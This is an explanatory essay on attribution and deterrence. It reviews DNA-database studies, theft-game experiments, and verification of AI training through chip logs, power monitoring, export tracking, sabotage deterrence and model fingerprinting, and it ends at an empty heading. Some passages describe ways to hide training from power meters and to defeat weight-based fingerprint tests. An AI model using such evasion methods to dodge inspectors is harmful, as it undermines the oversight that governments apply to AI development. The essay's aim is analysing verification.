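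Rivals differ in what they already know about an attack. The guilty party knows what it did, so a private message that names the right unit and operation is good evidence of the defender's ability to attribute attacks, even if it doesn't mention the method. If the defender accuses an innocent country, that country learns that the defender's attribution is unreliable. Other potential attackers cannot tell whether the accusation is true. To be deterred, they need to see that the culprit was punished, and they need either published evidence or confirmation from someone they trust.

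## What happened when offenders became easier to identify

DNA databases are close to a large-scale trial of better attribution. Police can compare the genetic profile from blood or skin cells at a crime scene with the profiles of people on file, and a match may lead them to a culprit nobody had suspected. People on file also know they have become easier to identify, because they had a DNA sample taken.

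The best studies of whether databases deter crime use changes in the law that put some offenders on file and left out very similar ones. Comparing everyone on file with other offenders would not show whether databases deter crime, because those on file have usually committed worse offences.

### The Danish expansion

Denmark opened its database in July 2000. At first the police could register only suspects in the most serious cases, such as murder, rape and robbery, and only when the profile was essential to an investigation. In May 2005 a new law extended registration to anyone charged with an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, which included burglary and simple assault.

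Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, used the timing of this law to measure its effect. Men charged in the spring of 2005 were much like men charged that autumn, but were far less likely to be added to the database. The police registered 4% of charged men in May and almost 40% in October. The researchers left out June to September because the police were short-staffed over the summer and slow to apply the new rules. They studied 66,911 charges against men aged 18 to 30, from the two years on either side of that gap.

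The police still failed to register many of the men charged after the reform, so simply comparing them with men charged before it would understate the effect of registration. Allowing for trends over time, the reform raised the chance of registration by 35 percentage points and lowered the chance of a new conviction within a year by a little over 2 points. If that whole drop came from the extra 35% of men in the database, registration lowered their chance of a new conviction by about 6.5 points.

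| Time since the charge | Share with a new conviction before the reform | Reduction due to registration | Reduction as a share of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15.3% | 6.5 points | 42% |
| 2 years | 29.8% | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 3 years | 37.5% | 4.7 points | 13% |

The often-quoted figure of 42% is the effect in the first year. The three-year estimate is much smaller and statistically weak. The effect was likely to shrink somewhat anyway, because an unregistered man who reoffended after the reform could enter the database at his next charge, which made the two groups more alike.

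This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that the date of a charge affected later crime only through registration. Several checks support the assumption. Men charged before and after the reform had nearly the same predicted risk of reoffending, based on their age, record and other characteristics. The researchers found no similar drop when they pretended the reform had happened in another year. A separate comparison between types of crime that led to registration more and less often also showed a fall in reoffending.

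Registration had its largest relative effect on first-time offenders, cutting their chance of a new conviction by 4.8 percentage points, or 71%, compared with 6.8 points, or 30%, for men with earlier charges.

### How strongly crime responds to detection

Convictions are an awkward measure of deterrence because a database also helps the police catch people. If registered men committed fewer crimes but the police solved a larger share of them, the number of convictions might not change.

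Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from detection by using the time it takes to process DNA. The Danish laboratory usually needed up to four weeks to analyse a sample, so a match could hardly have helped the police charge someone within three weeks of a crime. A fall in these fast charges must therefore come from deterrence. Slower charges reflect both effects, because deterrence reduces them and detection increases them.

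In the first year, registration reduced the chance of a new conviction after a fast charge by 43%, while convictions after slow charges hardly changed. If deterrence had been the only effect, those after slow charges should have fallen too. The researchers concluded that better detection had offset that fall, and they used the difference between fast and slow charges to estimate the size of the detection effect.

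Registration prevented an estimated 0.52 crimes per man over three years, a 32% reduction from a starting level of 1.63. It also raised the share of crimes police solved from about 40% to just under 45%, a relative increase of 12%. Dividing the 32% reduction by the 12% increase gives an elasticity of about −2.7, meaning that a 1% increase in the chance of being caught reduces crime by 2.7%. Earlier studies of police hiring found elasticities between −0.1 and −2, but hiring 1% more officers probably raises the chance of detection by less than 1%.

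The estimate assumes that deterrence works equally well on crimes the police solve quickly and on those they solve slowly. Even if the effects differed by 20%, the elasticity would still be between −2.4 and −2.9. Uncertainty about what the men believed matters more. Someone who has watched a lot of television crime drama may think a DNA database is nearly infallible. If registered men believed that their chance of being caught had doubled, when it had risen by 12%, then crime fell by only about 0.3% for each 1% increase in perceived risk. The deterrent effect could then shrink as they learned the truth.

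Fear of detection may not explain the whole reduction. Registered men aged 18 to 23 spent more time in education over the next four years, and those aged 24 to 30 spent about four more months in work. Staying out of trouble probably made it easier to study or work, which may in turn have kept some men out of trouble.

In the attribution model of Baliga and colleagues, a DNA match should strengthen deterrence because it typically points to one man for a crime that would otherwise have gone unpunished. The model predicts that registered offenders will commit fewer crimes and that nobody else will commit more. The Danish results support the prediction about registered offenders, but a simpler model, in which deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, makes the same prediction. The results therefore show that better identification can deter crime, but not that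 the more elaborate model correctly explains why.

### Why the American results changed

Every US state had a DNA database by 1999, and the states kept adding new categories of offender at different times. Doleac (2016), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, compared prisoners released in the year before each expansion with those released in the year after. Using records from seven states, she estimated that requiring a DNA sample reduced serious violent offenders' chance of a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders the reduction was 2.4 points, or 6%, and it became statistically insignificant when she controlled for the month of release.

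These figures come from a 2016 manuscript of Doleac (2017), which concluded that databases deter the people in them. An earlier version, Doleac (2012), found nearly the opposite. People who had served time for aggravated assault were 23% *more* likely to be convicted again within three years if the law required their DNA. She concluded that the greater chance of being caught outweighed any deterrence.

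In principle, a database that reduces crime can either raise or lower the number of convictions. Suppose 30 of 100 released prisoners reoffend and the courts convict half of them, or 15. If a database raises the chance of conviction to 70% and reduces the number who reoffend to 27, the courts convict about 19. If the number who reoffend falls to 18 instead, the courts convict fewer than 13 at the same conviction rate.

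The reversal must come from differences between the analyses, because the same databases can't have had opposite net effects on the same people over the same period. The early version used only assault convicts, followed them for three years and controlled for differences between states. The later one added murderers, rapists and robbers, followed everyone for five years and compared people released in the same state and year. It also accounted for the many prisoners who already had to give DNA before an expansion because of another offence. In the later analysis, rape and robbery convicts contributed most to the result for violent offenders, so the choice of sample could explain much of the reversal.

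The early estimate was also only marginally significant. The later one is more convincing because it rests on a broader sample and held up under several alternative specifications, but the result has changed sign once, so it deserves some caution. The Danish study is stronger evidence of deterrence because it used data on who was actually in the database and separated deterrence from detection.

### Whether offenders outside the database became bolder

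The Danish comparison could make the database look more successful than it was if the database deterred the people in it but encouraged everyone else. The comparison leaves out anyone the police had never charged, and it judges registered men against unregistered men. If the expansion had emboldened the unregistered men, the gap between the groups would have widened, and the researchers would have counted all of it as deterrence.

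Looking at total crime is the best protection against this mistake. After the Danish reform, reported crime was about 5% lower than it had been in April to June 2005, and reported burglaries were 5 to 10% lower. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large surge in crime by unregistered people, though something else could have contributed to the fall.

Doleac examined total crime more thoroughly. States with more crime collect more profiles, which can make large databases appear to increase crime. To avoid this problem, she predicted each database's size from the dates of the expansions and the state's conviction and prison figures for 1999. The expansions often followed a notorious murder or rape that officials thought they could have prevented if the culprit had already been on file. Such cases have little to do with trends in crime, so the dates provide a useful natural experiment.

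Doleac estimated that the growth of an average database between 2000 and 2010 reduced violent crime by between 7% and 45%, and property crime by between 5% and 35%. The ranges are wide but contain only reductions, and the crime totals include crimes by people outside the databases. In an article for Brookings, *DNA databases deter crime without filling prisons*, she wrote that criminality "wasn't redistributed or retooled, it was reduced". That fairly describes the net effect, but some unregistered offenders could still have become more active while registered ones cut back by more.

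Burglary is the only crime for which she found no significant reduction. She suggests that new offenders may have replaced those the databases deterred or helped imprison, and that police laboratories often gave burglary samples low priority. Replacement would look much like emboldening in the crime figures but have a different cause. A new burglar might move in because more unguarded houses were available, even if the police were just as likely to suspect him as before.

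The attribution model gives little reason to expect unregistered offenders to become bolder. Before the database, police investigating a burglary might have suspected a local man with a long record. If DNA from the scene now rules out everyone on file, police will no longer suspect that man instead of the real burglar. The database helps the real burglar only if police give up when they find no match, or move detectives away from cases without DNA.

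To find out whether the databases embolden people who aren't in them, researchers would need to follow such people in places where the databases grew at different speeds. The data would still be incomplete, because the police never identify the culprit in many crimes and may be especially unlikely to catch emboldened offenders.

### What a falling arrest rate means

In the 2012 version, Doleac found that the police were less likely to arrest someone for a new crime as databases grew. Enlarging a typical database by 12% would reduce the chance of an arrest by about 10% in murder cases, 3% in robberies and 2% in burglaries, with no significant change for rape. In the later version, few of these effects were statistically significant, although most estimates were still negative.

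Better identification can lower the overall arrest rate, even if no offender becomes harder to catch, because it can deter the offenders who are easiest to catch. Suppose careless offenders commit 60 crimes and careful ones commit 40. The police make arrests for 50% of the careless offenders' crimes and 20% of the careful offenders' crimes, or 38 of the 100. A database then raises the arrest rate for careless offenders to 60%, and they cut back to 20 crimes. The careful offenders still commit 40 crimes, and their arrest rate stays at 20%. The police now make 12 arrests for the careless offenders' crimes and 8 for the careful offenders' crimes, so the overall arrest rate falls from 38% to 33%, or 20 arrests for 60 crimes.

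Doleac's other explanation is that police who saw DNA contradict eyewitnesses may have become reluctant to arrest suspects without a match. That would spare some innocent people, but a missing match would also protect some guilty ones, much as the missing code snippet protected North Korea. Doleac also mentions anecdotal reports that jurors who expect forensic evidence hesitate to convict without it, which is known as the CSI effect.

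Arrest figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Total crime fell, so any increase in crime by unregistered offenders due to police caution was smaller than the reduction from deterring and imprisoning others. In Denmark, the share of charges that led to a conviction did not change at the time of the reform, so there is no sign that courts there began to treat missing DNA as evidence of innocence.

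Doleac takes the lack of a clear rise in arrests as evidence that databases reduce crime mostly by deterring people rather than imprisoning more of them. This would help explain why databases seem so cheap. She estimates that preventing one serious offence costs less than $600 by adding DNA profiles, about $7,600 by lengthening sentences and at least $26,300 by hiring police. The DNA figure excludes the fixed costs of laboratories and the loss of privacy.

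### Wrongful punishment in the laboratory

Researchers rarely know how often real courts make mistakes, but they can set the error rate in an experiment. Rizzolli and Stanca had 192 students in Milan play a simple theft game. Each player decided whether to take €10 from another participant, knowing that a computer might impose a €10 fine. Thieves kept the stolen money even if fined.

When the computer made no mistakes, stealing brought no profit, and players stole 29% of the time. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, players stole 81% of the time. When every thief was fined but so were half of the honest players, they stole 87% of the time. When thieves had a 25% chance of escaping the fine and honest players had a 25% chance of receiving one, players stole 77% of the time.

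These effects are very large, partly because the experiment started everyone at the break-even point. Without errors, theft gained nothing on average, and with any of these errors it gained €5. Where theft clearly loses money on average, the same errors might change few decisions. The direction of the effects still confirms that punishing honest people weakens the incentive to be honest.

In this version of the game, wrongful fines seemed slightly more harmful than wrongful acquittals. The difference was clearer in a second study, where each of 144 players made only one choice, but it depended on how much money they started with:

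| Error, affecting half of the relevant players | Starting money | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty players escape the fine | €10 | 75% |
| Honest players receive a fine | €10 | 92% |
| Guilty players escape the fine | €0 | 94% |
| Honest players receive a fine | €20 | 78% |

A player who started with €10 and faced wrongful fines could steal and be sure of ending with €10, or stay honest and risk ending with nothing. A player who faced wrongful acquittals could keep a safe €10 by staying honest, or risk it by stealing for a chance at €20. Most people value the first €10 more than the second. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting money to make the stakes comparable, the difference between the two errors' effects disappeared. The extra harm from wrongful fines came from what players stood to lose, and the experiment gives no sign that resentment of wrongful punishment led them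 to steal.

*Judicial error and cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2016) also found that punishing contributors and letting free riders go reduced cooperation equally. Participants could contribute to a common fund or keep their money and benefit from what others paid in, while an authority that sometimes made these errors punished people for failing to contribute.

These experiments test the attribution model's prediction about false alarms. In Rizzolli and Stanca's game, a mistaken fine falls on someone who could have stolen but did not, so the game does not test the harm from blaming one thief for another's crime. It also leaves out the effect of the defender's doubt, because the computer imposes fines at a fixed rate, whatever the players do.

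### Judges and governments that can hold back

In *Miscarriages of Justice in Judges' Mind*, Zarri (2025) asked participants to act as judges and decide both whether to convict and how severely to punish. They responded to the risk of either kind of error by adjusting the verdict and the punishment together, which Zarri calls "compensatory leniency". This supports the model's assumption that possible mistakes affect how much punishment follows from a piece of evidence. However, leniency can weaken deterrence only if offenders expect it.

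How leniency changes with confidence is just as important. A survey experiment can measure this for cyberattacks by describing the same attack to three groups, telling one that investigators are 50% sure of the culprit, another 70% and the third 90%, and asking each whether the government should retaliate. If nearly all the support for retaliation appears between two of these levels, the threshold is close to fixed, and a discovery like the snippet is more likely to backfire than if support rises steadily. Public opinion is only one influence on a government, so a survey of officials would be a better guide to its threshold.

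Whether identification deters offenders is harder to judge from indictments of foreign state hackers than from DNA databases. A burglar whose DNA profile is on file in Denmark expects a match to lead to a Danish court case, but a Chinese officer named by an American prosecutor may face little more than travel restrictions. If hacking continued after an indictment, that might show only that identification without much punishment does not deter. If known intrusions fell, the hackers might have stopped, or they might have changed their tools and become harder to recognise.

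The Danish study could get around this second problem by counting crimes that the police solved before DNA could help. A similar study of hacking would have to focus on attacks that victims notice regardless of who carried them out, such as those that shut down a service. It would also need a comparison group, perhaps unindicted hackers from the same country. Even then, governments may choose to indict when hacking is unusually intense and would probably have declined anyway.

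### An experiment that could show a backfire

A full test of the backfire results needs several suspects and a defender who can choose not to punish. The theft game imposed fines automatically, so extra evidence could not make the defender hesitate. If there is only one suspect, the defender cannot mistake one attacker's work for another's, and that confusion caused deterrence to collapse in the example of Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

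*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision makers saw a noisy signal of a defendant's guilt. The experiment examined how the noise and the size of the fine affected punishment and deterrence. Researchers could extend the design by adding a second potential offender and varying which of the two the evidence resembled.

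The Iranian example would make a practical test. In the model, the improved detection raises the share of openings that the two attackers use from 65% to 100%, a difference large enough to show up in a few dozen independent decisions. Real players would not follow the theory exactly, so a cautious experimenter would want to observe more decisions than that.

Testing the snippet example requires only one suspect but many more decisions. Reliably detecting the predicted rise in attacks, from 25% to 33%, would take about 460 independent decisions in each version of the game. Adding a third version, in which the snippet turned up after 40% of attacks, would make the test more distinctive, because attacks should then stop altogether. If a better chance of correct punishment simply deterred more people, attacks would fall from the first version to the second and again from the second to the third.

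## Records of computing power

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, over many rounds of calculation. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A developer can keep quiet about the training run, but it still has to buy or rent the chips, house them and power them. If a government banned some training runs, or required permission for them, the traces left by these activities would probably be its first evidence of a violation.

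The table lists the main traces. "Inference" means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. It needs much the same equipment as training.

| Record | What it can show | Whom it names | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and exports | Someone acquired enough chips for a large run | The recorded buyer | Purchases for inference or scientific computing |
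| Construction and satellite images | A site is big enough for a large run | The site's owner | A data centre that only does inference |
| Electricity use | The work has the rhythm of training | The site's operator | Lawful work with a similar rhythm |
| Cloud accounts | A customer rented a lot of computing power | The account holder | Large jobs other than training |
| Network traffic | Data entered or left a group of chips | The operator | Lawful transfers of large files |
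| Chip logs | Which model a chip was working on | The chip's registered owner | Incomplete paperwork for a lawful run |

A data centre's size is the easiest thing to observe about it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) writes that developers cannot hide the largest data centres from satellites and power-grid monitoring. But in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pointed out that a harmless model and a dangerous one can need the same hardware and differ only in their code and data. Shavit therefore proposed making the chips themselves keep records.

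### From a snapshot to a sample of the training

The scheme assumes an owner who would like to break the rules but only if it can still appear to comply. It works as follows:

1. Built-in software interrupts each chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's example this happens about once every ten days. If the owner knew the moment in advance, it could swap in other weights.
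2. The chip stores a hash, a short code computed from the copy. The hash does not reveal the weights, but the owner cannot later pass off different weights as the ones the chip held.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints of the whole model. It gives inspectors hashes of these too.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect its hashes.
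5. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. On a sealed group of computers that both sides trust, inspectors start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results. They do this for a few segments, because repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original.
6. If the transcript holds up, they use it to check whether the run followed the rules, for example on the amount of computation or the type of data.

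Inspectors need to find only one chip from the run. If a run used a share *q* of an owner's chips, and each of those had a chance *L* of saving a snapshot, then

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − q × L)ˢ

where *s* is the number of chips inspected. With a snapshot every ten days on average, *L* is 95% over a month. If a run used 1% of the chips for that month, inspecting about 240 of them would give a 90% chance of catching it. If it used 10%, two dozen would do.

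Training rules usually measure a run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equivalent to 30 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, so 232 inspectors may soon be too few.

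Shavit's design had several unsolved problems. Researchers had already forged transcripts that passed earlier versions of the re-running test. Because of small hardware differences, even an honest re-run would match the original only approximately, so inspectors had to tolerate some error. Shavit also expected that some chips would have to be exempt, since the same chips are used for work such as climate modelling. The scheme could then show only that an owner had not broken the rules on the monitored chips.

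### Exact re-runs

The problem of approximate matches now has a working but slow solution. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every operation while training a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat a step of that training on a single machine, even one with a different make of chip, and get exactly the same result. Inspectors would no longer need to allow a margin of error in which a forger could hide a change. But training this way was about five times slower than ordinary optimised training on the same machines, a slowdown that few leading developers would accept voluntarily.

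An exact re-run also can't reveal other runs, so a developer could publish a perfect transcript of a lawful model's training while using other chips to train a banned model. Inspectors would still need something like Shavit's snapshots to connect each chip with a transcript. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated logging weights on individual chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

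Checking inference takes less work, and it stops operators from using an obvious excuse, that the chips were busy serving customers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that if an operator records a few extra details, inspectors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly on many common Nvidia set-ups without slowing the operator down. The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number of records. If 1% were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

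*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips without relying on equipment that both sides would have to trust. It does not address undeclared chips, a limit shared by every method that examines declared equipment.

### Telling training from lawful work

An inspector who cannot read the chips' logs can still measure their electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly.

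In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection gives false alarms. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) had provided an estimate from simulated data. It found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. An operator could hide training by making the amount of work in each step very uneven. The most effective version of this method escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. For a developer in a race, the extra computation might be a bigger deterrent than the risk of being caught.

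The meter detects a rhythm that some lawful work also produces. Kimpson and his co-authors give the example of batch inference, in which a model works through a large set of tasks. A data centre that did this all day could keep setting off the alarm, so more readings would not clear its operator, and an inspector would have to look at the work itself.

Sensors already built into the chips give more detail. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings such as temperature, memory use and power to distinguish training from other workloads on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate overall, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. It detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads.

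Even at those rates, most of the alarms could be false. If 1% of the observed workloads were secret training, only about a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. A government would be unlikely to punish anyone because of an alarm alone, but it might well send an inspector.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor on the power cable of a single chip and compared its readings with recordings of the work the operator had declared. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. It would also depend on honest recordings, because when they included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any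 sign of a problem.

In Baliga and colleagues' attribution model, these tools affect detection and false alarms much more than misidentification, because the inspector usually knows who runs the building. They are therefore fairly safe investments, as long as detection improves faster than false alarms increase.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly rely on developers to report themselves. From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission has been able to fine violators since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents,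 with penalties of up to $1 million.

A report under these laws identifies the developer beyond doubt, because the developer wrote it, and can make a later lie punishable. But a developer that reports nothing leaves no record, and Rahman warns that a developer could split a large run across sites too small to attract attention, though this would cost more. One of Rahman's main remedies is a registry of chips, because splitting a run takes more chips in total.

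The United States may soon start checking where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and still a bill in mid-November 2026, would require ways to verify their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congress was considering the bill for the annual defence act. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's sponsors said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

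The bill allows inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips. One way to use signals is to send a chip a coded message and time the response. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow response proves much less, because the network may be congested, and a chip that doesn't respond may be broken or switched off.

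The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections but not random ones. The objection is sound, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. In written testimony to a House committee, Allen quoted a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had duplicated the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached them to other equipment.

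### Chips that go missing

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total computing power. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Much of the rest depends on Epoch AI's guess that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, which is based partly on comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

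Even a tenth of the estimated total, working together at 40% of top speed, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six weeks. An inspector choosing chips from an official directory would not pick any of these chips, because the directory does not list them.

Evidence of smuggling varies greatly in how clearly it identifies those responsible. American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through another company. If the charges hold up, that paper trail leads to particular people. The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is less clear. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap gives investigators a company to question but doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so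 chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Market and trade data are even less useful for identifying individuals. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is good evidence that someone was smuggling.

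Many of the chips that Chinese companies use never enter China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Remote rental is generally legal, but a rented chip's owner and user are often different companies in different countries. Resale further complicates the link between owner and user. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into American-based companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold their chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

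### When a record is evidence against its owner

If a snapshot from a registered chip shows no sign of tampering and matches the transcript, it is strong evidence against an owner that runs its own data centre. This is close to the ideal case in the attribution model, where an attack that would have gone unnoticed is detected and traced to one culprit.

If the owner rents its chips out, the same snapshot identifies only the owner. Investigators need the cloud company's records to identify the customer, which is why ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules that make providers verify who their customers are. Even then, the customer may be a front for somebody else.

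A training run on smuggled chips is even harder to attribute. Intelligence agencies might learn of it from an informant or an unusual power bill and still have several plausible culprits. Detecting more of these runs could weaken deterrence, as detecting more attacks did in the example where newly detected Israeli attacks looked Saudi. Tests that trace a finished model to its developer might later identify the culprit, but only if investigators can obtain the model.

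Clean records can also protect a guilty owner. Suppose an inspectorate thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is training a banned model, and that 40% of violators would use only unregistered chips. If inspections always catch the other 60% and find nothing at this company, the inspectorate's estimate should fall to 29%. A violator with hidden chips would benefit from the same inference, much as North Korea benefited from the missing code snippet.

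A government can avoid part of this problem by making the loss of a chip an offence in itself. It would then have to prove only that a registered owner could not account for its chips, not who used them or for what. Shavit proposes something similar for chips in production, where the last holder would be responsible for any that disappeared. Such a rule would sometimes punish victims of theft, but it would give every owner a reason to guard its chips and be careful about buyers. It would do nothing about chips that smugglers have already moved.

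### Deterring dangerous projects with sabotage

Courts and regulators cannot easily punish a foreign government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that powerful states will deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them. If one state came close to building an AI vastly more capable than its rivals', the rivals would fear that it would use the AI against them or lose control of it, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible methods range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to bombing data centres.

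Sabotage is partly deterrence by denial, since it can stop a project that the threat of sabotage failed to prevent. The state responsible is usually easy to identify, because the data centre is on its territory or belongs to one of its companies. The main difficulty is knowing whether a project is dangerous enough to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this kind of deterrence as stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it.

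Critics doubt that states can monitor a rival's AI projects well enough to know where and when to attack. Satellites can find a large data centre, and a power meter might show that it is training a model, but neither shows what the model will be able to do. A better algorithm could also bring a breakthrough without any new construction. Suppose a rival has 20 large data centres and one of them houses the dangerous project. A state that knows only this would give each site a 5% chance of being the right one. It could attack all 20, which would look like the start of a war, or wait for better information and perhaps act too late. Mistaken attacks on ordinary data centres would also weaken the threat, as false alarms do in the attribution model.

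One reply is that the most important projects are also the hardest to hide, because they need enormous sites and large staffs, and spies or whistleblowers can report the work's purpose as well as its size. This is persuasive for a project concentrated in a few places, but much less so for one that is spread out or depends on a secret advance in method. Another reply is that a state with nothing to hide could admit inspectors to avoid being attacked by mistake. Verified records would then make the threat more accurate, but the rival would also learn from them which buildings to hit, so a state might refuse inspections even if it was complying.

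Escalation would remain a risk even with better observation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become so resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks that only missiles could stop them, which would make the arrangement dangerously unstable. Even when covert sabotage works, its target may not recognize it. At Natanz, the Iranians spent months blaming faulty parts for the damage Stuxnet did. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and start again, and other developers will not learn that anyone carried out the threat.

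## Tests that trace a model to its developer

Records of computing power may never show who trained a model, especially if the developer used smuggled or rented chips. But once someone releases the model or offers it to customers, investigators can examine it directly. A model fingerprint is a feature that lets them recognise a model or its descendants, which are models that others have made by modifying it.

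Natural fingerprints are unintended traces of the random weights from which training starts, and they remain in the finished model's weights and answers. A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training its model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, then later try the prompt on a suspect model. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Ruichong Zhang, 2025) describes a case in which the prompts were rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and the answers were the modern characters. A model called Llama3-V gave the right answers, which exposed it as a copy of another model, MiniCPM.

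Planted fingerprints produce few false matches because an unrelated model would seldom give the planted answers by chance. But a developer that meant to release a forbidden model anonymously would have no reason to plant one, so planted fingerprints mainly help developers catch people who copy their work. Natural fingerprints can also help a government identify a developer that doesn't want to be found.

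### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents the most rigorous test of a natural fingerprint. The test starts from the assumption that two models are unrelated, meaning their training began from separate random weights, and measures how poorly the evidence fits that assumption.

The test relies on the fact that a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer, have no natural order. Shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Ordinary training also treats every position alike, so if the random starting weights had put the units in a different order, training would have produced the same model in that order. The simplest version works as follows:

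1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random and measure again. Do this 99 times.
3. See where the original measurement ranks among all 100.

If the models are unrelated, the original order is equally likely to have any rank. If one model is a modified copy of the other, its units are still in their old places, so the original order gives the closest match. The p-value is the original's rank divided by 100, so it is 31% if 30 shuffled versions match more closely and 1% if none does. Two unrelated models have exactly a 1% chance of producing a p-value of 1%, even if their developers used the same training data.

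A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with the unit it most resembles in the other, then checks whether the matched units occupy the same positions. Combining the results from every layer can give p-values as small as the software can record, about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models that share the design of Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta has published. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens, or pieces of words, more than a third of what Meta originally used to train Llama 2. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2.

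Someone who knows about the exact test can defeat it by rearranging a copied model's weights without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a sturdier version that lines up the two models' units before comparing them. This version has no guaranteed error rate, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. Its results for related pairs were practically zero. It still recognised a model after the researchers replaced part of any one layer with a newly trained substitute.

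None of these tests detects distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's output. Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent if it starts from its own random weights.

### Comparing the answers

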